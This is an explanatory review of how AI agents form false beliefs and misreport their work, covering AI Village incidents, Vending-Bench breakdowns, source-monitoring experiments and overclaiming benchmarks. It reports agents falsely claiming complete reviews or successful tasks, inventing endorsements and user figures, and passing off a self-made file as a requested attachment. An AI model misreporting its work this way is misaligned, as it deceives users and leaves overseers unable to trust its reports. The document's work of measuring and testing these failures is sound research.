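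The model in all likelihood wrote "Please deploy" itself, since Dwyer did not and the harness mostly passes text along. Mistaking the words for Dwyer's was a separate fault, and its cause depends on how the harness stored them. If the harness stored them with the role of user, the model read the label correctly and the harness was at fault. If the harness stored them as the model's own output, the model ignored the label.

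The monitoring cases suggest that the model causes at least part of the problem, since it wrote the human label itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models judge who wrote a piece of text partly from its content and formatting, not from labels alone. A short, polite instruction can therefore seem to come from a user even when it doesn't.

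To tell whether the harness or the model is at fault, the operator should check the role attached to the false message in the raw request that followed it. Screenshots cannot settle this because they show what the harness displayed, not what it sent. If the role is "user", fixing the harness may be enough. Otherwise the fault is in the model, and the harness can at most reject instructions that did not come through the user's keyboard.

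### Similar agents get mixed up

The AI Village ran several Claude models side by side, and they sometimes mistook one another's experiences for their own. In November 2025, when each agent was writing a blog, a reader left a comment about gullibility on Claude Opus 4.5's blog. Opus 4.5 mentioned the comment in the group chat at 10:29 one morning. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer the comment on its own blog, "as I mentioned earlier", though it had not mentioned this before.

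Sonnet 4.5 searched its four posts, but the comment wasn't on any of them. It told the others that this was the day's fourth "false completion", meaning a task that an agent wrongly believed it had done, and suggested that the comment didn't exist. Opus 4.5 then began to doubt that it had ever replied, though it had replied twice. When it checked, it misread the website's reply form as proof that it hadn't replied, and wrote a post about having hallucinated its reply.

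One mistake about who had received a comment led to a false memory in Sonnet 4.5 and a false confession from Opus 4.5. A real reader had left the comment, but Sonnet 4.5 misremembered which agent had received it. Opus 4.5 gave up a true belief on a colleague's word. An operator who traced only claims of success would have missed Opus 4.5's error, because its false statement was an admission of failure.

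The chat timestamps establish the order of events, so the evidence for this case is good, but the cause is less certain. A Claude model has to work out from text which Claude it is, and "Claude Opus 4.5" and "Claude Sonnet 4.5" differ by one word. Two other agents made related mistakes that month. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a post answering the same comment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 published an introduction wrongly describing itself as new to the project. If similar names are the cause, agents with very different names should make fewer of these errors, and a project could test this by renaming its agents.

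### Retelling adds detail

The charity Heifer International turned down the benefits tool that the Claude agents were promoting, but the agents came to treat its refusal as an endorsement. The emails show how this happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the first addition in its reasoning about the refusal, when it inferred that Heifer's staff must have read and reviewed the tool because they had replied. It then passed this on to the other agents as "social proof".

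Over the following emails, Sonnet 4.5 claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable and that a senior director had tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that other charities were joining. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Sonnet 4.5 also told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had measured how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had taken that measurement.

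That last claim is a clear source error, since the test did happen but the claim names the wrong tester. The first step was also a source error, because Sonnet 4.5 reported its own inference as though it came from Heifer. The addiction programmes are harder to explain this way, because nothing in the record resembles them.

Claude Opus 4.1 exaggerated even though its notes correctly recorded the refusal and the harness included those notes in every prompt. AI Village calls this doublethink. The false version was also more useful in a promotional email, which may have contributed.

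A second batch of emails suggests that agents can make false claims without first receiving a misleading message. No one had given the agents a false claim to repeat when they promoted their puzzle game. Most were accurate at first and began to invent things after about five to ten emails, but Sonnet 4.5 told a games presenter in its first email that it had followed his channel for years. All seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful, though it might have started inventing things if it had sent more.

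The order of the emails is strong evidence that the story grew, but weak evidence that the agents believed it. AI Village found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning, but when Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers, it wrote in its reasoning that they were meant to demonstrate relevance. An agent that chooses figures for their effect may not believe them, in which case its emails are not confabulation.

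### An expected event counts as done

Tracing a false belief may mean going back to an earlier mistake. One Claude agent reported its own daily fee to the FBI because it believed it had closed its vending business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) traces that belief to a much smaller error about a delivery.

The supplier had confirmed the order and given an arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were there and told its assistant, a second agent, to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. The agent took this for a serious fault. It also misremembered the rules, thinking the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the fee. It looked for a support team that did not exist and then declared the business closed.

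Most of the breakdowns in the simulation began the same way across different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. A person could have recovered by waiting until the afternoon, but Haiku sent threats every day, eventually giving one second's notice of legal action.

The agents knew that the delivery date came from the supplier's email, and the email was accurate, but they treated a future delivery as if it had already happened. This is close to what Schnider means by a failure of reality filtering, except that the misplaced event was in the future. In one run, knowing the time helped an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash recover after it had given up on its business. It noticed that an email about its goods was dated later than its failed attempt to stock them.

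### Does a full context window cause breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson tested a version of the idea that false beliefs multiply as the context window fills, and found little support for it. Their agents could see the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they looked up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the agent stopped making sales and the average day those 30,000 tokens were full was 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window was full.

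The paper concludes that growing input cannot by itself explain the breakdowns. The gaps between the day each model's window filled and the day it stopped selling support this, but the correlation between the two depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and would have filled its window only on day 111. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. This higher correlation does not prove that growing input explains the breakdowns, because an agent that does little each day will take more days both to fill its window and to get into trouble.

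A separate experiment directly varied the size of the context window. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see 60,000 tokens than when it could see 10,000, though each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely. A longer visible history may therefore make an agent perform worse, but agents with the smallest window still broke down.

The test also provides little evidence about full context windows. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so 30,000 tokens filled at most 30% of a window. This may reconcile the paper with Backlund's later remark to an interviewer that the models of the time broke down when their windows were very full.

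Later evidence on length is mostly indirect. Dwyer notes that the confusion over who said what seems to happen as a conversation nears the limit of the context window. He relies on reports from users, who may be more likely to notice such an error at the end of a long job than in a short chat. Newer benchmarks run longer, and Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year. But *AutoVend* (2026) points out that these benchmarks mainly score the money an agent makes, and that little can be learned from the final outcome about why an agent failed.

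In a longer job, an agent also goes through more compactions, rereads its notes more often and receives more messages from other agents, and each of these can introduce a false belief by one of the routes above. To separate these effects from that of length itself, researchers could give agents the same events with different amounts of irrelevant text in between, run each version with and without compaction, and count the false claims.

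## Testing whether a model can tell its own words from what it was given

Many of the documented false beliefs began when an agent mistook its own words for information from somewhere else. A trajectory can show that this happened once, but not how often the same model would do it again. To measure that, researchers have to give the model material of known origin and later ask it where each item came from.

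Psychologists have long tested whether people can tell their own words from words they were given. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts one of these tests for language models.

### The word-pair task

The model works through a list of word pairs. In half of them it is given both words, for example "bed" and "pillow", and copies the second. In the other half the second word is blank and the model generates one. It then labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

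The researchers tested six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. They arranged the conversation in three ways:

- The model does everything for one pair in a single reply.
- The model does the same steps over four turns of a conversation.
- The model goes through 10 or 20 pairs before it answers any questions about their source. It then sees only the first word of each pair and has to judge where the second came from.

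In both of the first two arrangements, all six models identified their own words perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the word was still in the model's context, and a model that always answered "internal" would also score perfectly on its own words. Some models did worse on supplied words. Over four turns, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma recognised only 47.9% of them, while Llama 3.3 recognised them all.

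Some of these errors began when the model copied the supplied word wrongly. The same small Gemma did this in 63.2% of the single-reply trials. If a model sees "pillow", writes "sheet" and then calls the word its own, the test marks the answer wrong, although the model did come up with "sheet". Copying errors were the strongest predictor of wrong answers about the source, but they don't explain all of them. In the four-turn trials, the small Gemma copied far more accurately, yet it gave the right source for only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly.

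### After a delay

The delay reversed the result. Without feedback, the models gave the right source for 76.34% of supplied words but only 38.46% of their own. Guessing would score 50%, so they did worse than chance on their own words and labeled most of them as supplied. Copying errors were not the main cause this time, since accuracy on correctly copied words was only slightly higher, at 79.1%.

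People tested on similar word pairs also mistake words they imagined for words they saw, though they do much better overall. Ranjan and colleagues think the result fits Johnson and Raye's theory that perceived items leave more sensory detail in memory than imagined ones. But it is hard to see what sensory detail a word could leave in a model that only takes in text.

A simpler explanation may be that the models found their own replies but not the researchers' messages before them. The whole conversation was supposed to stay in the context window, so a model could have checked whether the researchers' message contained a blank. But its reply had the same form in both cases, a word and a rating of how closely the pair was related, so a model that found only its reply could not have told the cases apart. If that is what happened, the test measured how well the models consulted a record they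 still had, which is easier than what an agent must do after compaction.

The models may also have been missing some of the record. The researchers ran them in the program Ollama with its default context length. Ollama's *Context length* page lists defaults from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the machine's graphics memory, while another Ollama help page gives 4,096. With the short default, the models could have lost the earliest pairs in the longest runs. But most models also did badly on the shortest runs, which probably fit.

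### Separating sensitivity from bias

A model can score 76% on supplied words because it can tell the sources apart, or because it says "supplied" most of the time. Signal detection theory separates the two. Treat "supplied" as the response to detect. The hit rate H is the proportion of supplied words that the model calls supplied, and the false alarm rate F is the proportion of its own words that it calls supplied. From the averages without feedback,

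H = 0.7634 and F = 1 − 0.3846 = 0.6154.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. This gives z(H) ≈ 0.717 and z(F) ≈ 0.293. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) ≈ 0.42

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] ≈ −0.51.

A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the sources apart. A negative c means a bias towards answering "supplied", and here the bias is strong. The models gave that answer about 69% of the time, although only half the words were supplied. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would be right about 58% of the time on each kind of word.

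When an agent reads its own notes, the bias could do more damage than the low sensitivity, because most notes are the agent's own writing. Suppose a memory file has 100 entries, 20 from users and 80 that are the agent's own guesses and conclusions. At these rates the agent would attribute about 64 entries to somebody else, including 49 of its own, so it would be wrong about three times in four when it reported that a user had told it something.

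These figures are only an illustration, because they average six very different models. Ranjan and colleagues warn against pooling and calculate d′ separately for each run. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ near zero, but Llama 3.3 averaged 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones, so a d′ of 0.42 describes none of them well. Notes also differ from the word-pair test because an agent that opens a note can see the item itself and may find clues in its wording.

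### Feedback and confidence

In half of the delayed runs, each message began by stating whether the model's previous answer was right. Accuracy on the models' own words rose to 56.68%, but accuracy on supplied words fell to 56.50%. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.33 and a c of almost exactly zero. So, on average, feedback removed the bias but did not make the models better at distinguishing their own words from supplied ones.

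Individual models reacted very differently to feedback. On the shorter lists, Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.28. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to −0.95, so it tended to give the wrong source. A model needs some information about the source to be wrong that consistently, so Gemma seems to have swapped the two answers. Feedback also led the models to miscopy supplied words more often, especially on the longer lists.

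Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In the trials without a delay, models were more confident when they were right. After a delay, their average confidence differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale between right and wrong answers. Without feedback, they were very slightly more confident when right, and with feedback, they were very slightly more confident when wrong.

Llama 3.3, the model that was best at telling the sources apart, showed the clearest split between accuracy and confidence. With feedback on the shorter lists, it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 34% of the time. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the figure would be 50%. Part of the reason is that Llama 3.3 was more confident about one source than the other. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

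Confidence ratings depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Llama 4 never chose the highest rating in 12,000 answers, and one of the larger Gemma models chose the lowest only three times. An operator who acted only on an agent's confident claims about its sources would mostly be responding to how that model tends to rate its confidence.

The study is limited because the models were small or old by current standards, the items were single words, and the models had no tools, documents or notes. Llama 4 has the most total parameters but did no better than some smaller models. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on the number of parameters active at one time, but a single model is weak evidence for this.

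### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same task with current frontier models, but several groups have asked newer models whether they wrote a piece of text. A model could answer by remembering that it wrote the text or by recognising its own style. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests only recognition by style, and calls it "amnesic" because the model has no record of having written the text.

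Models are bad at recognizing their own writing from style alone. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models 1,000 texts, 100 written by each model, and asked each model whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. GPT-5 almost never said a text was its own, while GLM-4.5 said so for nearly half.

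Earlier results were mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several studies in which models recognised their own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts one of these with a study in which models picked the answer they thought best. An agent that did the same would claim good work as its own and disown bad work, regardless of who had done it.

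Models can do better when the text is part of the current conversation. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. The researchers inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer, formatted as though the model had written it, and then asked the model whether any of its earlier words had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own words. With much stronger hints, it noticed 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

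Opus 4.5 thus had the opposite bias to the models in the word-pair test, accepting other people's words as its own. This was reasonable, because the inserted text carried the role label of the model's own messages. The direction of a model's bias may change with the set-up, so an operator can't apply a bias figure from one test to a different harness.

Results on longer records varied even more. Opus 4.5 could distinguish its own programming logs from other models' logs, but was close to guessing on chats. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. It was also more likely to identify a programming run as its own if the run had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the programming logs as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. Yet when the researchers replaced single turns in ordinary conversations, Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at spotting the replacements, scoring 0.80 on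 a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Models that could spot a replaced turn when asked almost never mentioned it when told only to continue the conversation. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. An agent may therefore correctly identify where text came from when asked, but never bring up a problem with the source while it works.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh et al., 2026) tested whether four open reasoning models noticed changes to their written reasoning. Even when the researchers warned the models and deleted the last half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. The models were also about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, so they seem to have noticed that something looked odd rather than that the words weren't theirs.

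In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent turns its history into notes, which none of the tests above covers. They built pairs of histories that contain the same claim from different sources. In one, the user says that they live in Seattle, and in the other, the claim comes from an unconfirmed report. They had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions.

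In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave a claim more authority than its source justified. The other combination avoided this only by leaving out every claim that the user had not made. On average, the models left out 74.0% of those claims, kept 8.2% with the source intact, and kept 17.8% in a form that implied too much authority. They therefore overstated the authority of about two thirds of the claims they kept.

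The models could have identified the source of each memory correctly. When Zhan and colleagues had a model go back to the labelled history and find the message behind each memory, its labels agreed with the reference labels 98.7% of the time. The source is therefore easy to recover while the labelled history exists, but the agent's later judgement depends heavily on what it wrote down.

### Building a source test for a deployed agent

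An operator can test an agent in its own harness by planting items of known origin in its work, letting enough time pass for compaction, and then asking where each item came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists the possible sources of a stored memory: users, documents, tools, observations of the environment, feedback, the agent's own reflections and other agents. For most purposes, five answers are enough: "a user", "a tool or document", "another agent", "I worked it out or made it up" and "it never came up".

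The test should use the same content whether the model wrote it or was given it. In the word-pair task, the models rated their own pairs 12.8 points more closely related than the supplied ones on a 100-point scale, so the words themselves contained a clue to their source. An operator can avoid this by running two copies of the agent. The first copy chooses the name "harbor" for a folder, and a user then tells the second copy to give its folder the same name. Both copies have the same fact in their history, and only its origin differs.

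The test should also include both firm and hesitant statements from each source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents reading a stored memory respond to how confident it sounds, not to where it came from. If users always sound certain and the agent's own guesses always sound tentative, the agent could score well by judging tone alone.

The delay should include at least one real compaction. There is some precedent for this in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026), which tests matched pairs of stated and unstated details after the original message has gone. The operator should save exactly what the model can see at the time of each question, and sort the items accordingly:

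| What is left in the context window or notes | What the question tests |
|---|---|
| the item and its source | whether the agent reads its record correctly |
| the item without its source | whether the agent guesses or admits that it can't tell |
| neither | whether the agent invents an answer |

When a model gives a wrong answer, the information it needed was often still available. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 set-ups for storing facts about users. When these failed, the evidence was ten times more likely to have been available than missing.

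The questions should ask about source and date separately, since an agent can remember that a user gave it a deadline but forget that this happened a month ago. "Where does that come from?" is better than "Who told you that?", which implies that somebody told the agent something it may have guessed. A few questions should deliberately contain a false assumption, because Long and colleagues found that a system can be good at admitting ignorance and still fail to correct a false assumption.

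The operator should put each question to a fresh copy of the agent, restored from the same saved point. Otherwise the agent may save its first answer and repeat it later. The operator should also have some copies write an ordinary handoff report that says who decided what, then check the sources the reports give for those decisions. Direct questions can bring out only provoked confabulations, and the agent may be more careful when a question makes clear that sources matter.

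Scoring takes many items. With 50 supplied items and 50 of the agent's own, a measured d′ of 0.42 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the agent might be unable to tell the two apart. With 200 of each, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. These intervals assume independent items, but the agent may well get several facts from one email all right or all wrong. An operator with fewer items can still detect a large problem, such as an agent that attributes nearly all its own guesses to users.

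### A two-week version of the two-run task

A source test does not show whether an agent acts on expired facts. Schnider's two-run picture task comes close to measuring this in patients, who have to tell the present run from an earlier one. In the closest published test for language models, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models a stream of changing values and asked for either the first value or the latest. For example, the category "visual art" is first impressionism and later baroque.

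The models gave the latest value correctly 94% of the time when each category had three values, but only 3% of the time when it had 300. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, and under 1% were made up. *Unable to Forget* (2025) had already found that models increasingly give earlier values instead of the current one as updates accumulate. Models differed widely in the newer study. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost as well on latest values as on first ones, while OpenAI's o1 was excellent on first values and very poor on latest ones.

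All the values in that test were in the context window, and none came from the model's own work. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to an agent's situation. It uses paired scenarios in which stored memories compete and differ in whether they still apply. Neither study tests whether an agent can tell one period of its own work from another. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the one described next is a proposal.

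The agent works for two simulated weeks in the same office, with the same colleagues and the same kinds of task. The operator prepares 80 possible events, such as "Priya approved the travel budget" or "the Tuesday backup failed", and divides them into four groups of 20. The agent's context is compacted between the two weeks. On the second Friday, the operator asks fresh copies of the agent whether each event has happened that week.

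| Last week | This week | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| happened | happened | yes | the agent missed or lost this week's event |
| happened | did not happen | no | it took last week's event for this week's |
| did not happen | happened | yes | it missed or lost this week's event |
| did not happen | did not happen | no | it invented the event or tends to say yes |

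The measure of confusion between the weeks is

W = Y₁ − Y₀,

where Y₁ is the proportion of "yes" answers for events that happened only last week, and Y₀ is the proportion for events that never happened. Suppose one agent says "yes" to 12 of the 20 events from last week and 2 of the 20 that never happened. Its score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Another says "yes" to 12 of each and scores zero. The second agent makes more false claims, but it isn't confusing the weeks. It may be reporting whatever usually happens in an office, or it may just agree with the question. An agent that remembers nothing would also score zero, so the operator has to report the correct "yes" answers alongside W.

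The operator should also question a copy of the agent on the first Friday, before there is an earlier week to confuse with the present one. If the copy already gives many false answers then, the second week isn't the cause. A further version could keep the dates in the compaction summary for half the agents and remove them for the rest. If W falls only when the dates are kept, the agents can use a date but can't tell that an event is old without one.

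Some copies should get a task instead of a question, to test whether they act on an event from the wrong week. For example, in a run where Priya approved the travel budget last week but not this week, the operator could tell the agent to book the flights if she has approved the budget this week. An agent that checks before booking has avoided the error, even if it would have answered wrongly from memory.

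## Measuring how often agents misreport their own work, and whether it is confabulation

Tests with planted items can show what one agent gets wrong under one set of conditions. To find out how often agents make false claims during a job, researchers compare agents' reports with logs of what they did. The percentages are high, but they can't all be compared directly, because some are shares of all jobs and others are shares of failed jobs or of users' complaints. A high rate also doesn't show that agents confabulate, because a false report can be a lie or a habit that training has rewarded.

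### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a common claim agents make about their own work, that they have read everything the user gave them. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five jobs. In one, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief. In another, it checks a collection of mathematical proofs, and in the other three it reviews a code repository for problems. All the files in a job fit into the context window of every model in the study, so lack of space can't explain why an agent skipped some.

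Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own software, such as Claude Code or Codex. A program counted a file as read if the tool results the agent received contained even one line that appears only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file completely in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

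A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports from those 774 runs with the list of files each agent had seen:

| What the report did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silent reports as misleading, which gives 80.4%. Only the false claims can be confabulations, since an agent that says nothing about a gap has not stated anything false. False claims occurred in 35.9% of all 1,140 runs. Counting only false claims changes how the models compare. Grok-4.6 misled users in about 76% of its incomplete runs but made a false claim in only 10%. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports, 59%, but all of them contained a false claim.

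The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that read from every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that somebody had to check the files again.

These rates apply to demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and scattered the evidence across files because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they tuned the jobs mainly against Claude Opus. Their prompts also asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. Any false answer was therefore what clinicians call provoked, meaning given in response to a question, and the study doesn't measure how often agents volunteer such claims.

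### Does delegating the work help?

Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that report back to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models, requiring subagents in half of them and forbidding them in the other half. Agents with subagents were more likely to read from every file, though the improvement was not clear for GPT-5.6-terra. But when their review was still incomplete, their report misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This rate was higher than without subagents for the Claude models, and at or near 100% either way for the GPT models.

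Delegation also makes a false claim harder to classify. The subagent's tool calls are in a separate record, so the main agent may have only the subagent's word that it read everything. If that claim is false and the main agent repeats it, the main agent has been misinformed. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (its report on how it tested the model) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But agents that worked alone, with no subagents' claims to rely on, also misled users.

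### Reports from real programming work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work rather than a benchmark, using SWE-chat, a collection of logs that programmers chose to share. They picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 reports that described work and that they could assess. One researcher checked every claim against the log up to the report, and another verified the result.

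Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate for such sessions is between about 33% and 42%. Nearly all the model responses in SWE-chat come from Claude models, so this rate may not hold for agents from other companies.

"Unfaithful" claims include false claims and claims that the log does not support, even if these happen to be true. In one case, an agent filtered a checking program's output down to a line with the number of files checked (236), then reported "All clean", although that line showed only that the check had run.

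To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different sample, 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Because an agent can also withdraw a true claim, as Opus 4.5 did with one about its blog reply, the researchers compared each claim with the log. They left out another 56 claims whose truth they could not determine from the log.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
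|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the changes had gone to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | an untested guess about silent audio, stated as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "deployed and healthy", based on a check of an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. Most of these claims are very different from inventing a colleague. The agent had usually done real work and overstated it, and the technical explanations are about the code, not the agent. The subtype closest to falsely claiming to have run tests is a wrong account of whether or when the agent did something, or of what that action changed. It covers only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%). In one of them, an agent said it had added a tooltip in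 seven places, but one of these was a button for which it had prepared the code and never added the tooltip.

Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 programming sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, a figure that is also widely quoted.

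That is a share of episodes, not sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, which would have occurred in fewer than 18% of sessions even if no session had more than one. The true number of false reports is probably higher, because the data doesn't include cases where the developer didn't notice the false report or fixed the problem without comment.

Inaccurate self-reports became a larger share of the problems developers had with agents between February 2025 and April 2026. This doesn't mean that agents made more false reports, because developers had fewer problems per message over the same period. The increase in share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line.

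### Claims of success after a failure

A third way to measure the problem is to compare the agent's last message with the state of the system it worked on. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this for simulated customer service, where an agent may announce a refund that isn't in the database. Eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks and claimed success in 35.6% of those failures, or about 6% of all runs. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

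On a second benchmark, in which agents use simulated email, shopping and music apps, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs that included an explicit status report. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o, and Advani counted only agent designs that sometimes report failure.

A false claim of success is weaker evidence of confabulation than a false claim to have read a file. The agent has a record of which files it opened, but a database can end up in the wrong state without any sign of it appearing in that record.

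How often a model misreports also depends heavily on what it is doing. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 versions of everyday tasks with some added pressure, such as an official-looking notice, a threat to the agent's future use or a corrupted file. Another language model judged the reports and found misleading ones in 24.84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 1.73% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. Yet Opus 5 had falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. It may be more careful in reporting whether a payment went through than in reporting how much it has read. Zhang and colleagues call the misleading reports deceptive, but they judge only what a report says and make no claim about intent.

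### What nobody has counted

None of these figures covers invented colleagues, meetings or identities. Claudius's Sarah and o3's mailing list are known from individual cases, and nobody has measured how often agents invent such things.

The closest measurements are from 2025. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze agents at moments where earlier agents had gone wrong and asked various models for the next action. They looked for actions that contradicted the agent's instructions, its history or what it could observe. In one group of cases, a simulated colleague asks something the agent cannot know, such as which department organised a meeting. DeepSeek's chat model answered Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user. An automated judge marked between 27% and 50% of the responses in this group as hallucinated, depending on the model. Because the researchers chose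 moments likely to cause trouble, agents in ordinary work should hallucinate less often. The judge also agreed with human raters on only about three quarters of a test sample.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured false claims about abilities. In its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, models have no tools but receive requests that require a particular one, such as a request for the current time in a certain village. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, invented a tool or its output 34.8% of the time. The larger, newer Qwen3-32B did so 5.1% of the time with reasoning off and 8.8% with it on.

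More recent work on long-running agents has mostly collected cases. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers try to break agents with email accounts and lasting memories. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, such as deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Developers have also begun to track false claims, but mainly those about finished work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic.

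An operator could estimate the rate of invented people by listing everyone an agent mentions and checking the names against the staff directory and the agent's inbox. Each invented person should count once, at the first mention. If such events are rare, it takes many logs to learn much. When someone checks n independent days of work and finds no invented person, the highest rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

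(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 clean days, the agent could still be inventing somebody about once every hundred days.

### Three explanations for one false report

Suppose an agent reports that it read all 40 files in a folder, but its log shows that it opened only 31. It worked alone, and the record of those 31 files was in its context window when it wrote the report. Cases like this are common in OverclaimBench, and they are hard to compare with amnesic patients because the agent still has the memory it needs.

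To call the report a lie, we need some sign that the agent noticed that nine files were missing. If it did notice and hid the fact, that would explain why the record did not help. But the agent may also have failed to use the record, since the tests with replaced turns showed that a model does not necessarily use everything in its context window.

Sometimes an agent's actions suggest that it knew its report was false. In an AgentDecept task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes similar behaviour in agents with broken tools or missing files, several of which made a file themselves and passed it off as a download. An agent has little reason to make a substitute unless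 it has noticed that the original is missing. But an agent that finds such a file in its folder a week later may sincerely take it for the original, as o3 seems to have done with its placeholders.

If the agent was confabulating, it wrote what a review report usually says without consulting the record, as the strategic retrieval account predicts. Contradictory notes also suggest confabulation. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 recorded both a refusal and a supposed endorsement from Heifer. An agent that wanted to hide the refusal from charities would not have needed to write the false version in its own notes.

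The remaining possibility is that training taught the model to claim success. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing report and rewarded both. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never separated doing the work from reporting it. Either way, the model would write "I reviewed every file" at the end of a review regardless of what its record contained.

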